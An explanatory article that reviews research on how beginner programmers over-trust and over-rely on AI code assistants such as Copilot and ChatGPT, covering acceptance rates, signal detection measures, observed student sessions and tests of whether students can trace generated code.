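# How Novice Programmers Over-Trust AI Code Suggestions

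## What a code assistant shows a beginner, and what over-trust means

AI code assistants are programs that write source code, either from a request in ordinary language or from the code already in a file. Most of the early ones targeted professional programmers, but beginners use them too. *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments* (Lepp and Kaimre, 2026) found that 87.8% of survey respondents in a first-year Java course had used one for that course. Students in or just past a first university programming course, which computing teachers call CS1, have to judge the assistant's code before they can reliably write code themselves. They may over-trust the assistant, which means believing its output more than its accuracy on the task warrants. A student who does this can end up with a faulty program, or a working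 one with parts that the student neither needed nor understands.

In *The Widening Gap* (2024), Prather, Reeves and colleagues watched 21 CS1 students solve a short C++ exercise with access to GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT. When one student, P8, typed "while" to begin a loop, Copilot filled in a loop that added up the numbers the user entered, even though the instructions were not to sum them. P8 read the suggestion, correctly decided that it was not what the exercise needed, and ignored it. But in the interview afterwards, P8 complained of unnecessary suggestions and recalled being "initially confused because I thought that Copilot was giving me the right answer". Whether the remark referred to that loop or to a later suggestion, P8 had the right idea and doubted it because Copilot suggested something different.

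### Two kinds of assistant

An inline suggestion appears in grey in the editor, at the point where the student is typing. *It's Weird That it Knows What I Want* (Prather, Reeves and colleagues, 2023) reports that in Copilot the grey text runs from one line to several, and that the student can press Tab to accept it, press Escape to reject it, or keep typing to ignore it. The student doesn't have to ask for a suggestion. According to GitHub, starting a class or writing a comment in plain English is enough to trigger one, and Copilot tries to match the context and style of the surrounding code. The VS Code editor now also offers "next edit suggestions", which can appear elsewhere in the file and change several lines at once. GitHub gives verified students unlimited completions for free.

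Accepting or rejecting a suggestion takes about one keystroke, but a beginner may need a minute to work out what six grey lines of suggested code do. Some students press Tab to see the code in place and then rework or delete it. A log that counts keystrokes still records this as an acceptance.

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT gives code only in reply to a written request, and usually explains it. The student has to describe the problem, or paste in the teacher's description, and then transfer the answer to the editor. There is no single key for accepting the answer, and a student can copy the whole program, copy three lines, or take only an idea. P8, for example, took from ChatGPT's solution the idea that the program needed one variable for positive numbers and another for negative ones. This makes reliance on a chat assistant harder to count than reliance on inline suggestions, though the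 request does record what the student thought the problem was.

### What the exercise asks for and what the tests check

*Programming Is Hard* (Becker, Luxton-Reilly and colleagues, 2022) describes how CS1 students typically practise on dozens of small exercises, which automated assessment tools check. P8's exercise is a typical example. The program reads any number of integers from the user and reports whether more were positive or negative. The solution needs a loop, a condition and two counters, and the students had been introduced to loops two weeks earlier. Other courses set exercises of about the same size, such as counting the negative values in an array or finding the position of the last zero.

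Athene, the automatic grader in P8's course, compiles the submitted program (translates it into a form the machine can run), runs it on prepared inputs, and reports how the output compares with the expected output. Many teachers keep these inputs hidden. Such tests check the program's behaviour on a sample of inputs, but not how it produces its output or whether the student could explain it.

A suggestion can be right, wrong or unnecessary for an exercise. It is right if it does what the program needs at that point. It is wrong if it does not compile, or if it compiles but gives a false result for some valid input. It is unnecessary if it does something the exercise does not ask for, like the summing loop, even though it may run correctly. Unnecessary code is awkward for a grader, because a program that counts the positives and negatives but also keeps a running total it never prints will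 pass every test. It can still do harm while the student is writing the program. Another student in the same study accepted a line that added each number to a total, then went back to create the missing variable so that the line would work.

### Over-trust and over-reliance

Research on automation distinguishes trust, an attitude towards a machine, from reliance, which is what people do with its output. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a paper on health information, takes this distinction from Lee and See. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), people who over-rely typically do not intend to hand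 over responsibility.

For beginners' code, the definition of over-reliance should also cover accepting output that is not needed. A student who cannot tell that a summing loop is irrelevant to the task has made the same kind of error in judgement as one who misses a bug.

Over-trust, an attitude, and over-reliance, a behaviour, often occur together, but not always. P8 briefly gave Copilot too much credit but did not accept the loop, so there was some over-trust and, at that point, no over-reliance. A student with ten minutes left before a deadline may instead doubt the code and submit it anyway. Raees and Papangelis note more generally that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust much. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of what students accepted. Neither measures learning, because a student who accepts only correct and relevant code makes no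 error of reliance but may still be unable to write the next program alone.

### Why the acceptance rate is a poor gauge

The easiest behaviour to record is the acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that a student accepts. In the 2024 study by Prather and colleagues, it ranged from 10% to 53%. A high rate does not by itself show over-reliance, because it includes both good and bad acceptances. For the same reason, Raees and Papangelis excluded from their review any experiments that recorded only how often people agreed with the AI.

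Suppose an assistant displays 100 suggestions, 80 right and 20 wrong (leaving aside unnecessary ones), and three students respond as follows.

| Student | Right ones accepted (of 80) | Wrong ones accepted (of 20) | Acceptance rate | Share of wrong ones accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 14 | 90% | 70% | 1.1 |
| B | 50 | 2 | 52% | 10% | 1.6 |
| C | 72 | 18 | 90% | 90% | 0 |

Students A and C have the same acceptance rate, but A rejects wrong suggestions more often than right ones, while C accepts nine in ten whether they are right or wrong. The share of wrong suggestions accepted, which is 70% for A and 10% for B, is a better measure of over-reliance than the acceptance rate. But B's low share might mean either that B can tell good code from bad or that B is reluctant to accept anything.

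Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates these. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI advice by treating the acceptance of correct advice as a hit and the acceptance of incorrect advice as a false alarm. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has that proportion of the curve below it. So z of 50% is 0, z of 84% is about 1, and z of 16% is about −1. A student's score is z of the hit rate minus z of the false-alarm rate. Student A's hit rate is 76/80, or 95%, and A's false-alarm rate is 14/20, or 70%, so A scores 1.64 − 0.52 = 1.12. Student B's rates are 62.5% and 10%, so B scores 0.32 − (−1.28) = 1.60. A student who accepts right and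 wrong suggestions at the same rate scores zero, whatever that rate is.

The response bias c measures the general readiness to accept suggestions. It is minus half the sum of the same two z values, and a negative value means a lean towards accepting. A's c is about −1.1 and B's is about +0.5, so they differ mostly in how readily they accept suggestions and less in how well they tell correct ones from incorrect ones.

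Suppose A keeps the same ability but becomes strict enough to accept only 2 of the 20 wrong suggestions, as B does. The formula predicts that A would then accept about 35 of the 80 right ones, while B accepts 50. Teaching A caution alone would therefore remove most of A's over-reliance, but A would also reject a lot of good code, and would need better judgement to accept as many right ones as B. Caution would help C much less, because C can accept fewer wrong suggestions only by accepting fewer right ones in the same proportion.

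B is not obviously the better user of the tool. A judges 82 of the 100 suggestions correctly (76 accepted, 6 rejected) and B only 68, while a student who accepted everything without reading would score 80. If the aim is to get through the work, A's habit looks sensible and accepting everything looks nearly as good. For a beginner, though, the two errors have different consequences. Rejecting a right suggestion means writing a few lines oneself, which was the point of the exercise, whereas accepting a wrong one may leave a fault that the student cannot find.

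With only 20 wrong suggestions, each d′ above has a standard error of about 0.4, so a difference of 0.5 between two real students could easily be chance. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 also has no finite z. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), which uses the same formula, replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of trials. A student who accepted none of the 20 wrong suggestions would then count as having accepted 2.5% of them.

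Code suggestions also differ from the advice that researchers usually study. Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 decisions in ten datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to deepfake videos, and found people stubborn rather than gullible. People switched only 34% of the time when the AI correctly contradicted their first judgement, and they kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases when the AI was wrong. But they had a first judgement to defend, and a beginner who sees grey text after typing one word often has none, so this stubbornness probably does not apply to beginners.

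### How often the tools are right

Whether a given level of trust is too high depends on the tool's accuracy, which has changed a lot. In 2022, students had good reason to expect mistakes from Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's Codex model. When James Finnie-Ansley and colleagues gave Codex the exam questions from an introductory course, it scored around 80% across two tests and ranked 17th in a comparison with 71 students, according to a 2023 paper by Prather and colleagues. Becker and colleagues report that Codex solved 29% of the problems on a separate benchmark written by its developers, and 70% with repeated attempts.

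Later models do much better, though the choice of model still matters. *CodeEval* (2026) tested 15 of them on 602 Python problems at three levels of difficulty. The best, the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1, solved 90.5%, and the worst solved 21.1%.

Lepp and Kaimre provide the most direct recent evidence on coursework. They pasted the full text of six programming tests, in Estonian, into five chatbots that their students used, and marked each first reply as they would mark a student's. The course follows an introductory Python course, so the tests are somewhat harder than CS1. Of the 30 programs, 28 scored at least 15 points out of 16, while students averaged 14.6 and 13.4 on the course's two tests. The other two programs scored zero because they did not compile. One had a misplaced quotation mark and the other lacked an import line, both of which a compiler flags immediately. Each chatbot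 had only one try at each test, and four of the five were free versions, so the result is rough, but it is evidence against the idea that current tools are often wrong on clearly stated beginners' exercises.

Unnecessary code was much more common than wrong code. All five chatbots wrote complete sets of methods for reading and changing an object's data, although the instructions were to create them only if necessary. For sorting, all five used constructs from outside the course's core material. Some added methods that nobody had asked for, which students rarely do. The markers did not count these as errors. The chatbots were weaker on short questions about concepts than on whole programs, so a student who asks for an explanation may get a worse answer than one who asks for code. For example, all five wrongly stated that a Java interface cannot contain constants.

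Accuracy falls when students put the request in their own words. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied 917 students in a CS1 course in C who had to write their own prompts. In 47.6% of 2,636 sessions, the assistant's first reply contained code that failed the hidden tests, even before the researchers planted any faults. The share ranged from 33% for counting negative numbers to 93% for binary addition. Many of these failures began with the request. In one example, the student asked the assistant to reverse part of an array when the exercise said to sort it, and the assistant returned code that reversed it. The model was GPT-4o-mini, which is small and by now old, so it surely caused some of the failures itself, but the study does not report how many. A stronger model would not have helped the student who asked for a reversal. A student who checks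 such code only against the request will find nothing wrong, even though it does not solve the exercise.

All of these figures are for code that someone asked for, so they don't measure how often an inline suggestion is right when the assistant has only half a program to work from and the exercise text is in another window. Copilot's summing loop was a reasonable continuation of a program that reads numbers, but it was no use for P8's exercise.

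## How to recognise over-trust while a student works

A teacher has to infer how much a student trusts a tool from what the student types, deletes, looks at and says. Two lab studies with James Prather as first author, from 2023 and 2024, show well what to look for, because in both a researcher sat with one student at a time and noted what happened.

### First contact with Copilot

For the 2023 study, Prather and colleagues observed 19 CS1 students at an American university in April 2022 who had never used Copilot. Each had 30 minutes to write a C++ program based on the game Minesweeper. The program reads a grid of mines and empty cells and replaces each empty cell with the number of mines around it. The students thought aloud as they worked and could use their notes and the internet as well as Copilot.

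In their first session, all 19 beginners accepted at least one suggestion, and 17 rejected at least one. The observations include 93 accepts and 64 rejects, where a reject meant that the student saw the suggestion and typed something unrelated. Accepts make up 59% of these decisions, but this differs from the usual acceptance rate because one person taking notes probably missed many suggestions that students typed past.

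Thirteen students accepted at least one suggestion and then deleted it unchanged, which Prather and colleagues call backtracking. One student found it annoying "when I hit tab and it wasn't at all what I needed". The researchers conclude that novices may accept code without reviewing it carefully. That is plausible, but some students press Tab only to see the code in place, so it helps to watch what they do before deleting it. A student who reads the inserted lines and then removes them has judged the code, though late, whereas one who removes them only after running them and getting an error message has relied on the compiler to find the problem.

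Some students typed out a suggestion character by character instead of pressing Tab, which Prather and colleagues call a slow accept. One student typed out a for-loop this way, pressed Tab for the contents of the loop, and later typed out the next loop. A slow accept is easy to mistake for independent work, and it won't appear in a log that counts only Tab presses. It isn't necessarily a bad sign. Prather and colleagues suggest that students may be unsure about inserting large amounts of code they did not write, and that typing it out may even help them learn.

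Many students spent most of their time adapting Copilot's code and wrote very little from scratch. This is part of what the researchers call shepherding, where students spend most of the session trying to get the tool to produce the code they think they need. The researchers consider shepherding a possible sign of over-reliance. Whether it is one depends largely on whether the student can say what is wrong with the current version. A student who keeps rejecting code for a good reason is using judgement, even if this is a slow way to write a program.

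A drifting student hesitantly accepts a suggestion, plays around with it, deletes it and starts again with the next one, without any direction of their own. Prather and colleagues think such students might be suspicious of the tool. If so, drifting involves over-reliance but little over-trust, and telling the student that Copilot makes mistakes would not help much, because the student already suspects this and has no other plan.

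Two students came closer to real over-trust. One accepted many suggestions, including some that could not have helped, and said near the end that Copilot seemed to be "generating what I'm thinking". The other accepted suggestions for several minutes while acting and talking as if Copilot would also check the program for correctness, as the course's automatic grader did. Such a false belief about what the tool does is the clearest evidence of over-trust an observer can get, but observers can hear it only if students talk while they work.

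### What went wrong for the students who struggled

The 2024 study used the exercise about positive and negative numbers, with a limit of 35 minutes. Prather and colleagues added an eye tracker to record where each of the 21 students looked, and interviewed the students afterwards. The students were already familiar with the tools, because their professor had programmed with Copilot in front of them since the first day of the course and had often discussed its wrong or misleading answers.

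Twenty of the 21 students finished, but the researchers judged that ten had struggled, because they showed at least one metacognitive difficulty, meaning trouble judging their progress on a problem or whether they understood it. Five of the eight difficulties in the table come from an earlier study of the same exercise, done before generative AI. The other three, Interruption, Mislead and Progression, are new.

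| Difficulty | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forming | The student has a wrong idea of how to solve the right problem | P14 expects an "if" to repeat like a loop |
| Assumption | The student has a sound idea for the wrong problem | P4 counts even and odd numbers |
| Dislodging | A wrong idea survives rereading the exercise | P4 reads the exercise five times without noticing |
| Location | The student rushes through the early stages and misjudges how far along the work is | P9 has nearly all the conditions but no loop |
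| Achievement | The student will not give up a wrong solution that seems nearly done | P1 keeps patching nested loops |
| Interruption | The student cannot concentrate because suggestions keep appearing | P13 forgets an idea while reading Copilot's |
| Mislead | The tool leads the student down a wrong path | P11 and P21 |
| Progression | The student is behind in the course and, through false confidence, unaware of it | P7 asks the researcher how a loop stops |

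The paper's summary table and written cases disagree about which of the new difficulties seven students had. The table gives Progression where the written case describes Interruption, or the reverse, so the two labels were probably swapped. According to the written cases, four students had Interruption (P1, P4, P13 and P14), three had Progression (P7, P8 and P17) and two had Mislead (P11 and P21).

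Of the three, only Mislead directly involves believing the tool too much. Students who experienced Interruption were often irritated with Copilot. P1 told it, "No, go away, please stop what you are doing", and P4 told it to shut up, but both still stopped to deal with its suggestions. A student can lose a lot of time to a tool without trusting it, so a teacher should not assume that a student staring at a grey suggestion believes it.

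### Two students whom Copilot misled

P21 read the whole exercise and the sample runs, then typed a comment describing the program. Copilot suggested a line that created five number variables, num1, num2 and so on. P21 accepted the line and deleted the fifth variable because the sample input contained four numbers. P21 said, "Did they say how many entries? I'm guessing it's just four entries." But the exercise said the user could enter any number of integers.

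P21 then decided the program didn't need a while loop or a for loop, and wrote the same block of code four times, once for each variable. Copilot supplied the condition each time, so the work went quickly. P21 tried the program on the sample inputs, said "That looks like that's it!" and submitted it, but it passed 1 of 25 tests.

P21 saw from the test report that the program needed a while loop, but could not get its condition right. One attempt was `num < 0 && num > 0`, which no number satisfies. Eventually P21 pasted everything into ChatGPT, skipped the explanation in the reply, copied the code's structure and passed all the tests.

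Prather and colleagues attribute the mistake to Copilot's row of variables. The sample input probably contributed, since it happened to contain four numbers, which seemed to confirm the idea. P21 asked the right question aloud, about what the exercise required, but guessed the answer instead of going back to read the exercise. A teacher standing nearby could have noticed this.

Reasoning aloud, P11 chose a while loop because the number of repetitions was unspecified, and accepted Copilot's condition for it, which was correct. Inside the loop, Copilot suggested `total+=num;`, although the program had no variable called `total`. P11 accepted the line, created the variable, and from then on wrote a program that added numbers instead of counting them.

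P11 could have seen from the missing variable that the line belonged to a different program, but treated it as something to fix. P11 then ended up with separate totals for positive and negative numbers, another accepted block of code and a loop that never ended. P11 asked ChatGPT for hints and made some cosmetic changes before rereading the exercise and discovering the mistake. The counters still had no starting value, and ChatGPT, apparently using older versions of the code, advised adding the user's input again. P11 needed about 21 minutes in all.

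P11 accepted a suggested summing loop and changed the program to fit it, whereas P8 rejected a similar suggestion and kept to the original plan. Changes like P11's are visible on the screen. If a student adds new variables, makes new assumptions about the input, or describes the task differently just after accepting a suggestion, that is a good reason to ask what the program is supposed to do.

Sometimes the mistake starts with the student. P4 misread the exercise and typed a condition that tested whether a number was even. Once the program also had variables for even and odd numbers, Copilot suggested long blocks that solved the even-or-odd problem, and P4 accepted them. This kind of mistake is harder to spot than P11's because the student's plan doesn't change. P4 seemed to know exactly what to do, and the suggestions fit the code already written. After several failed submissions, P4 reread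 the exercise yet again and exclaimed, "I've been doing this wrong the entire time."

### Students who had a plan

The eleven students without metacognitive difficulties varied in how they used Copilot. P2 read the exercise and said, "I need a while loop because it needs a sentinel", meaning a special input that ends the list. P2 named three variables num, pos and neg, and ignored nearly all of Copilot's suggestions while writing the loop, including some wrong ones. P2 then made one slow accept for an "if" and one ordinary accept for the conditions that followed it. P2 accepted 2 of 20 suggestions and finished in under seven minutes.

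P19 chose the same three names and accepted far more code. With those names in the file, Copilot suggested the entire while loop. P19 read it carefully and looked back at the exercise before accepting it. P19 then typed "if", read and accepted the suggested output section, and corrected its wording to match what the grader expected. The session took five minutes.

Copilot wrote most of P19's program and little of P2's, but both students had decided what the program needed before they looked at a suggestion. P20 worked similarly, glancing at suggestions and dismissing one with "No I don't want that." Prather and colleagues borrow Marvin Minsky's term "negative expertise" for this ability to recognise quickly what will not work.

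P19 looked back at the exercise after seeing the suggestion and before accepting it, when doing so could still affect the decision. This is a particularly useful behaviour for a teacher to watch for. P4 and P11 also reread the exercise, but after they had built a good deal on the wrong idea.

### Did struggling students accept more suggestions?

Prather and colleagues report that students with metacognitive difficulties accepted 34.1% of Copilot's suggestions on average, against 24.5% for other students, but these averages do not match the paper's table of individual students. If the difference is real, a high acceptance rate would give teachers a simple warning sign.

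In that table, the ten students with at least one difficulty have acceptance rates of 17, 18, 20, 22, 31, 31, 37, 46, 50 and 53%. The eleven students with none have rates of 10, 17, 22, 23, 24, 28, 28, 29, 31, 31 and 33%. The 18% belongs to P1, who is listed with five difficulties and was the only student who did not finish. The published averages match these rates only if P1 is counted as a student without difficulties.

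| Grouping | With difficulties | Without difficulties | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published (P1 among those without) | 307 / 9 = 34.1% | 294 / 12 = 24.5% | 9.6 points |
| Corrected (P1 among those with) | 325 / 10 = 32.5% | 276 / 11 = 25.1% | 7.4 points |

The first number in each cell is the sum of the students' percentages, and the second is the number of students. The published standard deviations, 12.5% and 6.6%, also match the grouping with P1 in the wrong place, so the error almost certainly came from sorting the students incorrectly.

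The corrected gap of 7.4 points has a standard error of about 4.8 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −3 to +18. Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that the groups are equally varied, gives a p of about 0.14. If the two kinds of student accepted suggestions equally often, a gap at least this large would still turn up about one time in seven. The published grouping also misses the usual 5% threshold, with a p of about 0.07.

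Three struggling students, P13, P14 and P21, account for the whole difference in acceptance rates. They accepted about half of the suggestions they saw, while the other seven struggling students averaged 25.1%, the same as the students who did not struggle. A very high rate may still be a sign of difficulty, since four of the ten struggling students went above 33% and none of the others did. But a teacher who used 33% as a cut-off would miss the other six, including P1. Prather and colleagues warn against measuring novices' use of the tools by what they accept.

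Time separates the two groups better. In the same table, the students with difficulties took 22.7 minutes on average and the others took 12.0. This comparison is partly circular, because a longer session gives the researchers more behaviour to label. Time is also not a reliable sign for an individual student, since P16 took more than 26 minutes and showed no difficulties.

### Finishing without understanding

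In the earlier study of this exercise, without AI, 11 of 31 students ran out of time, and all 11 realised they could not solve it. In the 2024 study, nine of the ten struggling students finished with AI tools. Prather and colleagues doubt that these nine would have managed alone, and believe that most of them came away with an "illusion of competence", thinking they understood more than they did.

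P7 is the clearest example. After opening ChatGPT, P7 said, "I use ChatGPT more like a personal tutor than an answer solver", and asked it for instructions but not the full answer. ChatGPT replied with six steps and then a complete program. P7 read the first step, scrolled down and copied the program, saying this was to understand it. The program had a loop that P7 could not follow, and it did not quite do what the exercise asked. P7 went back for a second program and copied that too. Near the end, the program needed an extra line break, and ChatGPT supplied the statement. P7 said, "That's all I forgot, I knew that was the right place." The finished program passed every test.

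P7's account suggested one small gap in understanding, but the recording shows that P7 did not know how a loop stops. For a teacher, the sign to look for is this mismatch between what the student says and what happens in the session, which the finished program doesn't reveal.

The evidence is thinner for some of the others. The researchers did not test understanding afterwards, so they inferred the illusion from what students said and did. P17 copied a whole program from ChatGPT, then said it "acts like a teacher", which sounds like P7. But in the same answer P17 said, "I really don't understand code at all". P8 said "I am a failure" on seeing how simple the missing step was. Neither remark suggests much confidence, so students may overrate how they used the tool while being realistic, or even too harsh, about their own ability.

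### Copying from a chat assistant

When a student uses a chat assistant, an observer can read the student's requests and compare the code in the replies with what the student hands in. Rahe and Maalej (2025) did this in *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* with students in a first-semester Java course at the University of Hamburg. They deliberately chose an exercise that the chatbot, which ran on GPT-3.5, usually got wrong. The students first had to find a weakness in a given piece of code and write a few lines that made it fail with a particular error. They then had to repair the code. Only 8.8% of the chatbot's 80 solutions to the first part were correct.

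Of the 37 students in the analysis, 23 used the chatbot. Rahe and Maalej compared each submission with all the code the chatbot had produced for that student so far, and counted a similarity above 90% as a close match. Fifteen of the 23 users (65.2%) submitted a close match at some point, but none did so on the first attempt. Most of them seem to have tried the problem themselves, failed, and then handed the rest to the chatbot. A teacher who watches only the first few minutes would see no copying.

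The researchers also looked at cases where a student asked for code between two submissions. In 62% of these cases, the next submission was closer to the chatbot's code than to the student's previous attempt. When the researchers read the changes one by one, they found that the student had submitted the generated code with no meaningful change in 54.3% and had followed a written explanation in only 2.5%. Most students dropped their own approach when the chatbot offered another, although the new one was usually wrong too.

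These numbers don't necessarily show over-trust. Students could submit as often as they liked without penalty, and the system tested the code immediately, so submitting the chatbot's answer was the easiest way to check it. A student could do this once without believing the answer was right, but repeated submissions are harder to explain as checking. Many students submitted a program, got an error, pasted the error into the chat, submitted the new code and got another error. In the whole experiment, students only twice asked the chatbot to explain one of its answers that had turned out to be wrong.

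One student, 28X, got stuck in this cycle even though the chatbot had found the answer. The chatbot's first correct solution contained the word "static", which the test system rejected. The chatbot removed the word from the first line of the code, but 28X copied only the lines below it and repeatedly told the chatbot that the error was still there. 28X took nine minutes to get from the correct solution to a successful submission. The student could not see which part of the code the error message was about, so having the correct answer did not help.

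In another session, the chatbot claimed that the teacher's code had no weakness and that the exercise had no solution. The student, GCL, concluded that the researchers had set an impossible task as a trick, and left. This is a single case, but it is a direct example of over-trust because GCL believed the chatbot over the people who had written the exercise.

Amoozadeh, Nam and colleagues (2024), in *Student-AI Interaction*, found more variety on ordinary exercises. They watched 15 CS1 students work on three Python tasks with ChatGPT available in the editor. A third of the students' 60 requests were just the text of the task. For 18 requests, the student took the entire answer without visibly evaluating it. For 23, the student took an idea from the answer and wrote the code themselves. One student, for instance, asked how to round a number in Python, read about the function and then completed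 the task alone. For the other 19, the student read the answer, used none of it and asked again.

Three of these students worked in almost the same way. Each pasted in the full text of all three tasks at the start, made one request per task and moved on without going back over the work. Two of them got all three tasks right and the third got all three wrong. A teacher watching them work could not have told which students had the right answers, and the correct results don't show whether the two successful students had checked the answers or been lucky.

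### Signs to look for, and what they can miss

The table lists signs that distinguish over-reliance from productive use in these sessions. Each sign has exceptions, so a teacher should treat it as a reason to ask the student a question.

| What to watch | Suggests over-reliance | Suggests productive use | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the student looks before accepting | Only at the suggestion, or nowhere in particular | Back at the exercise, like P19 | A student who reads both and misunderstands both |
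| What changes after accepting | The student's idea of the task | The suggested code, to fit a plan the student has already stated | A clear plan for the wrong problem, like P4's |
| Accepting and then deleting | The cycle repeats with no new idea | The student gives a reason or keeps a useful part | The reasons of a student who works silently |
| What follows a failed test | A request for another complete program | A question about the cause, or a change that tests one idea | Small changes that are really guesses |
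| How the student uses a chat answer | Copies all of it and cannot explain a line | Takes one idea and writes the code | A student who retypes the whole answer by hand |

A teacher with a large class cannot sit beside every student, but might hope to find such signs in a log. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried this in *To Tab or Not to Tab* with 55 students in a second programming course. Their tool, Clover, offered single-line suggestions from Google's Gemini 3 and occasionally included a deliberately unsuitable one, such as `count--` where the student needed `count++`. A student who accepted it failed what the researchers call an attention check.

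Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with Tab also failed more of these checks (correlation 0.73). Part of this correlation comes from how the two were measured. A student who pressed Tab at every suggestion would fail every check, however well they understood the code, and accepted checks also count towards the Tab rate. The correlation therefore shows that accepting suggestions readily is risky, but not that these students were worse at telling good code from bad. Neither measure was closely related to success on the task, as the correlation with the number of tests passed was −0.10 for the Tab rate and −0.17 for failed checks.

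The time a student spends on a suggestion before acting is even harder to interpret. Longer times were weakly correlated with fewer failed checks (−0.26) and fewer passed tests (−0.17), but with 55 students neither correlation is clearly different from zero. A long pause can mean careful reading or confusion, and a quick rejection can come from a student like P20, who sees at a glance that the code is wrong.

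Even a simple acceptance rate depends on what counts as accepting a suggestion. In Clover's log, the average student accepted 18.4 suggestions without changing them, accepted and immediately edited 17.7, accepted and deleted 0.6, and ignored 36.3. If only the unchanged ones count, as Hutchison and colleagues prefer, the acceptance rate is about 25%. If the edited and deleted ones count too, it is about 50%. Teachers who compare acceptance rates from two tools need to know which definition each one uses.

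Some newer tools remove most of these signs because students hardly see the code. In *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* (Geng, Mulla and colleagues, 2025), nine CS1 students and ten advanced students built a web application with Replit, which writes the program from chat requests and does not show the code by default. Both groups rarely opened the code. They spent most of their time trying out the application and asking for changes, so an observer would seldom have seen them accept or delete code.

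The remaining sign is whether and how students test the program, which would be worth watching with older tools too. Geng and colleagues cite a study by Majeed Kazemitabaar and colleagues in which CS1 students ran the AI's code only 60% of the time, and 13% submitted AI-generated code without running it. But running a program is weak evidence of checking when the student tries only the example from the exercise sheet. P21 ran the program before submitting it, but the sample inputs did not expose the mistake.

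## How to test whether a student can judge generated code

When a student submits faulty AI code, the submission does not show whether the student missed the fault or never read the code. To find out whether students can judge code, a teacher has to show them some and ask a question they can answer only by reading it. A good question is what the code will output for a given input. Students do not have to accept or reject the code to answer, so the question does not directly reward those who accept every suggestion or those who distrust every suggestion.

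### Understanding the task but not the code

Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, gave a test of this kind to 32 students at Northeastern University. All had completed exactly one computing course, an introductory Python course equivalent to CS1. Each student did five tasks, for a total of 160. The code came from Code Llama, one of the strongest openly available programming models in June 2024, when the researchers built the test. For each of five problems, they chose eight pieces of code, four correct and four faulty.

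In each task, the student read a description of the problem with one example and typed the results that three inputs should give. Then the student saw the code and typed what it would actually return for the same three inputs, in a different order, or ERROR if it would crash. Afterwards the student saw the right answers and wrote about what had happened. Because students typed their answers, they could not pick the right one from a list by luck. The description and the code were separate parts, and students passed each part only if they got all three answers right.

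Students passed the description test in 95 instances (59.3%) and the code test in 52 (32.5%). In 55 instances, they understood the task but not the code. The other figures in the table come from subtraction.

| | Passed on the code | Failed on the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on the description | 40 | 55 | 95 |
| Failed on the description | 12 | 53 | 65 |
| Total | 52 | 108 | 160 |

Students who understood the description passed on the code 42% of the time, against 18% for those who did not. Understanding the task helped, but most students who understood it still failed on the code. Requiring all three answers to be right makes both pass rates look low. Averages in the paper's appendix work out to about 81% of single predictions right from the description and about 45% from the code, which is still a large gap.

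Some of the failures came from confusing descriptions. Beginners in an earlier study had written the descriptions, and Zi and colleagues kept only those that led Code Llama to write correct code at least 90% of the time. A description that works for a model can still confuse a reader, and students complained of this in 12 instances. Students who did not grow up speaking English got 68% of the predictions based on descriptions right, while the other language groups got 82% and 88%. The groups did not clearly differ on predictions based on code.

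### One faulty function, step by step

One of the problems, reverseWords, asks for a function that reverses each word in a list and then sorts the list alphabetically. The faulty version does both and then reverses each word again. If the input is cat, dog, ape, the function should return epa, god, tac, but the faulty version returns ape, dog, cat.

| Step | Correct version | Faulty version |
|---|---|---|
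| Reverse each word | tac, god, epa | tac, god, epa |
| Sort | epa, god, tac | epa, god, tac |
| Reverse each word again | (no such step) | ape, dog, cat |

The correct code returns epa, god, tac, and the faulty code returns ape, dog, cat. A student who answers from the description writes epa, god, tac for both versions. That answer is wrong for the faulty version but earns full marks on the correct one, even if the student hasn't read the code.

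Therefore, only faulty code can show whether a student can read code, and only if the fault changes the result for the chosen input. The list dad, mom would be useless here because both words read the same backwards, so the two versions return the same result.

A student who thinks the two reversals cancel out and leave only the sorting would give another wrong answer: ape, cat, dog. This student has read the code but misunderstood the order of the steps, so they need different help.

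Zi and colleagues found that students did much better on correct code than on faulty code (t = 6.219, p < 0.0001). One would expect this if many of them answered from the description, but the result does not show why they did better on correct code.

### Automation bias or trouble reading the code?

Of the 32 students, 29 gave the same answer for the description and the code at least once when the code would have returned something else. The researchers had reminded them that the code might have bugs and that the point of the study was to find them. Only three students said they had gone wrong by assuming the code was correct. Zi and colleagues suggest that the cause was automation bias, the tendency to take a machine's output as correct and overlook evidence against it.

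Carrying over a wrong answer was widespread, since 29 of the 32 students did it, but that count doesn't measure how often each student did it. Each student made 15 predictions about code, and one carried-over wrong answer was enough to be counted. If the chance were 15% on each prediction, independently, 91% of students would be counted (1 − 0.85¹⁵ = 0.91), which is 29 out of 32. Answers within a task are probably correlated, so the real rate was probably higher than 15%. The count can also include students who misunderstood the description and then repeated the same wrong answer for correct code.

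Another explanation is that the students could not trace the code (work through it line by line to see what it does), so they reused the answer they already had from the description. A student who does this writes the same answer as one who trusts the code too much.

The students' written comments strongly support this explanation. Eighteen of the 32 said that the code used Python features they did not know, and 13 mentioned unfamiliar library functions. Both versions of reverseWords contain `[::-1]`, which reverses a string, and one student wrote, "I have never seen two colons used like that before." Another mistook recursion, a normal technique in which a function calls itself, for an error and predicted errors throughout, so that student, if anything, trusted the code too little.

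Half of the students also reported at least one case where they could see that the code was wrong but could not predict its output. Ten of these 16 could point to exactly where the code and the description disagreed. They might well have rejected the code in an editor, but the test counts them as failing. The 32.5% therefore measures how well students can trace code, and probably underestimates how often they could tell that the code was wrong.

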